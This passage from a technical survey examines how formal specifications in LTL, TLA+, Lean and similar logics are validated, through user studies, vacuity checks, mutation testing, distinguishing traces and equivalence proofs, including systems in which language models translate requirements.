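That study also shows that changing the logic can remove some difficulties and add others. Suppose a philosopher who wants ice cream (w) must eat it (e) before it melts. If a trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(w → F e) is enough. With infinite traces, the writer also needs a proposition for "melted" and clauses stating that the ice cream eventually melts, that it stays melted, and that the eating comes first. But finite traces cause other problems. The requirement "Whenever the light is on, it is off at the next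 step and on again at the one after" rules out every finite trace in which the light ever comes on. Seven answers missed that each "on" state requires another "on" state two steps later, so the trace can never end.

A reviewer usually has to decide whether a specification rules out every bad run, which is harder than judging one trace. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on this task, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

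On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred an English version to raw formulas or decision trees, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy among the three formats.

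There is less evidence on richer logics. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students reading Z, a specification language based on set theory. The students recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but were right about logical implications only 79% of the time and about incomplete operations 63%. These tasks differ too much from the LTL ones to show which logic people read better.

### Vacuity checks and mutation

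A program can find some errors without asking anyone what they meant. Guaranteed service, G(r₁ → F h₁), holds trivially if client 1 never makes a request. To detect this, a model checker can replace "F h₁" with "false" and check the result:

G(r₁ → false), which is equivalent to G ¬r₁

If the system passes this check too, no request ever occurs, and the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run with a request. That run must also contain a later grant, because the system satisfies the original formula, so the reviewer gets an example of the requirement being met.

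The same method applies to other parts of a formula. The checker replaces one part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. If the system still passes, that part had no effect. In the mutual exclusion formula G ¬(h₁ ∧ h₂), replacing h₁ with "true" gives G ¬h₂. A server that never grants a lock also satisfies this stronger formula, which exposes the empty pass that P's documentation allows. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM formalized vacuity in 1997. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and each such pass pointed to a real problem. The problem persists in AI-written specifications, such as the nine TLA+-Bench modules that passed without ever leaving their initial state.

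Mutation changes the system instead of the formula. Take the lock server with a queue, and suppose its specification contains only mutual exclusion.

| Change to the server | Mutual exclusion | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| It grants the lock without checking that it is free | Fails | The specification catches this bug |
| It puts new requests at the front of the queue | Passes | The specification allows a client to wait forever |
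| It sometimes swaps the first two clients in the queue, but never the same client twice | Passes | The specification does not fix the order of service |

The second result shows that the specification is missing a requirement for guaranteed service. The third change may be harmless, depending on whether the order matters, which only a person can decide. Mutation therefore lets people consider specific questions about behaviour instead of the vague question of whether a specification is complete. Expecto applies the same idea to contracts by testing them with shuffled answers.

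These checks take more work in a proof assistant. A change to the system usually breaks the proof even if the property still holds, so to find out whether it does, an agent would have to prove the property again or find a counterexample. To guard against contradictory assumptions, the agent can construct one example that satisfies them all. The xv6 theorem wrongly assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. This test would not have caught that error, because a machine could behave that way.

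A formula can also pass every vacuity check and still be wrong. The mistaken formula for "exactly one state" passes because each part of it affects whether the formula holds.

### Choosing between formulas by judging runs

Somebody who can't read a formula may still know whether a particular run is acceptable. NeuroSTAR has a language model judge runs on which candidate formulas disagree, but a person can judge them instead. For two formulas φ₁ and φ₂, a program searches for a trace that satisfies

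(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂)

If no such trace exists, the formulas have the same meaning and the choice doesn't matter.

Some traces are more informative than others. Suppose the candidate specifications require a grant at the next step, within two steps, within four steps, or eventually. A trace with a grant after three steps satisfies only the last two, so deciding whether that trace should be allowed eliminates half of the candidates. A second trace can then reduce the remaining two to one. Comparing candidates in pairs could take three traces.

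*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARTEMIS that uses this method. In one example, an autopilot must pull the aircraft up when a sensor exceeds its limits, provided that the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. A language model splits the requirement into fragments and proposes several readings of each in FRET's structured English. For instance, "upon limit" applies when the sensor first exceeds its limits, and "whenever limit" applies at every step while the sensor exceeds them.

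Each ARTEMIS question covers one fragment and shows only the variables that matter for it. In the autopilot example, three traces were enough to choose among nine readings of when the pull-up must happen, whereas comparing pairs could take eight. A trace cannot always halve the set of candidates. If the candidates were "after exactly one step", "after exactly two steps" and so on, each trace could satisfy at most one of them, so rejecting a trace would eliminate at most one candidate.

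Mendoza and colleagues measured accuracy and effort separately, on 218 requirements from aviation, medical ventilators, robotics and other fields. For accuracy, each system generated ten formulas per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts had accepted. The experts accepted up to 64 different formulas for a single ventilator requirement, which shows how ambiguous requirements can be. ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best rival system with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times with GPT-4.1. The rivals included direct prompting, nl2spec and fine-tuned models. The gain comes from translating into structured English first, since the test did not involve judging traces.

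For effort, they compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk, an earlier system that compares candidates in pairs.

| Measure | LTLTalk | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces needed for any requirement | 93 | 11 |
| Average reduction, all requirements | | 1.74-fold |
| Average reduction, more than ten candidates | | 2.52-fold |
| Largest reduction for one requirement | | 10.83-fold |

A program judged these traces using an expert's formula, so the test left out the errors people make when they misunderstand a trace or get tired. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates. On its own, the model failed to produce an acceptable formula for 14% of the requirements within 1,000 attempts. In such a case, the questions could lead a user to the least bad candidate without any warning that all of them were wrong.

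One remedy is to consider every formula up to a certain size. Roy and Huang (2026) do this for finite-trace LTL in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, with up to 5.1 million candidates. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The program's current hypothesis requires only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup. The program therefore shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. When the user rejects the run, the program eliminates the hypothesis.

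Their system identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 more on average, or 2.5 when it considered only runs possible in a known environment. Again, a program answered in place of a user. If a real user gave one wrong answer, the system would permanently eliminate the correct formula.

Participants in Greenman's studies did best at judging traces, which is encouraging. But they were applying a formula they could see, while users of these systems compare a run with their own intentions. A large study of students learning Alloy, which Alcino Cunha described at the Dagstuhl seminar, also gives reason for some caution about counterexamples. Alloy displays a counterexample when a specification is wrong, but according to Chechik and colleagues, neither counterexamples nor any other hint in the study improved what the students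 retained. Only hints that gave the exact location of an error improved their immediate performance.

For secrecy, the reviewer has to judge a set of runs rather than a single run. Suppose client 1's private data is 0 or 1, and client 2 can get the lock at step 5 or step 9 in either case. These four runs satisfy generalized noninterference but violate observational determinism. A reviewer who says that this server leaks nothing has chosen generalized noninterference, the more permissive formula, perhaps without knowing either name.

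### Proving equivalence to a reference

When a trusted specification already exists, a new one can be compared with it. The Lean benchmark CLEVER does this strictly, counting a generated specification as correct only if a Lean proof shows that it is equivalent to a reference specification that the model could not see when writing its own.

For two LTL formulas, a program always settles the question. In Lean, even two natural definitions of a sorted list need an argument:

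∀i. i + 1 < n → a[i] ≤ a[i + 1]

∀i ∀j. i < j ∧ j < n → a[i] ≤ a[j]

Here n is the length of the list. The second definition implies the first, by setting j to i + 1. The first implies the second by induction on j, since a[i] ≤ a[j] and a[j] ≤ a[j + 1] together give a[i] ≤ a[j + 1]. Current provers can do this easily, but specifications that describe the same result in very different terms can require much longer proofs. A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether two specifications are equivalent.

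A proof that a specification is equivalent to a reference is strong evidence only if the reference is right. Feng and colleagues traced 16 apparent mismatches on VERINA to faulty references. New requirements usually have no reference. A team could have two models write specifications independently and study any disagreement, but both models might misread the requirement in the same way. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar raised a similar concern about using one model to write both the code and its specification.

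### Explanations and timelines

A model can also explain its formula in English. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements five times each and explain every formula. They found the explanations helpful when grading the 450 formulas. They also recommend ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline, but they did not test whether explanations or timelines help non-experts find errors.

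One of their examples shows what an explanation would have to reveal. A ship's system must permit manual override (p) when automatic control is active (a), except under two special conditions (e and h). GPT-5 mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

If e is true, the left side is false, so the implication is true whether or not the system permits the override. The formula requires the system to permit the override in some cases but never forbids it. Only about 5 of the 30 translations of this requirement were correct. An explanation such as "override is permitted except under conditions e and h" would match the requirement and hide the mistake, because it describes the intended formula. A timeline that a program draws from the written formula cannot repeat that kind of error, though a reader may still overlook what is missing.

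Rewriting a formula can also make it easier to read without changing its meaning. In an experiment that Chechik and colleagues summarize, Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin tested 181 people on formulas without temporal operators. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. They then wrote a program that simplifies formulas in this way, and a second experiment with 57 people provided strong evidence that it improves comprehension.

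Seminar participants differed on whether a model should also judge specifications. One group strongly rejected using language models for verification and wanted them to generate and explain candidates for people to choose from. Another group listed using models as judges among the promising approaches for tasks without a conventional test.

### What each logic lets a reviewer do

| Logic | Comparing two specifications | Testing one on an example | Stating the requirement |
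|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | A program always finds a distinguishing run or proves that none exists | A program can check any repeating run | Short for common patterns, long for many clients |
| HyperLTL | Always possible with only "for all" quantifiers, but not in general | A program can check a small finite system | Secrecy takes one line |
| TLA+ | Model checking can compare small instances | TLC can run a small instance | Covers any number of clients and complex data |
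| Contracts in Dafny or Verus | An SMT solver may succeed | Possible if the contract can be executed | Can use named functions on data |
| Lean or Rocq | Needs a proof or a counterexample that someone has to find | Possible if the definitions can be executed | Can use any concept that the writer defines |

The table favours LTL for finding disagreements, and richer logics for stating requirements in familiar terms. "Exactly one state", which experts got wrong in LTL, is easier to express if a formula can refer to positions in time:

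∃n. h₁(n) ∧ ∀m. (h₁(m) → m = n)

In English, client 1 holds the lock at some time and at no other time. Greenman and colleagues suggest that language designers consider letting users label positions and refer back to them. They did not test whether this reduces errors.

The danger in a rich logic is that a definition can make a good-looking formula meaningless. Suppose a Lean specification has a function *holder* that gives the owner of the lock at each time, and defines holds(i, n) as holder(n) = i. Mutual exclusion is then

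∀i ∀j ∀n. holds(i, n) ∧ holds(j, n) → i = j

This is true of every server, because a function has only one value at each time. If a bug made two clients each act as if it held the lock, the specification could not express the problem. A reviewer who reads only the formula would see nothing wrong.

LTL does not fully prevent this mistake, because somebody could compute h₁ and h₂ from a single variable that records the owner, so they can never both be true. The vacuity check would not reveal the mistake, since each client holds the lock at times. Mutation would reveal it, because mutual exclusion still passes when the server is changed to grant the lock without checking that it is free. In Lean, an agent could instead try to prove the theorem without using any facts about the server. If it succeeds, the theorem places no constraint on the server.

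Trying to prove a property can expose other kinds of errors, such as those Cheng and colleagues found in TLA+ specifications. But a specification with many definitions also needs deliberate tests of those definitions. Pamela Zave told the Dagstuhl seminar that 62% of the code in her Alloy model of network architecture was there only to validate the model.
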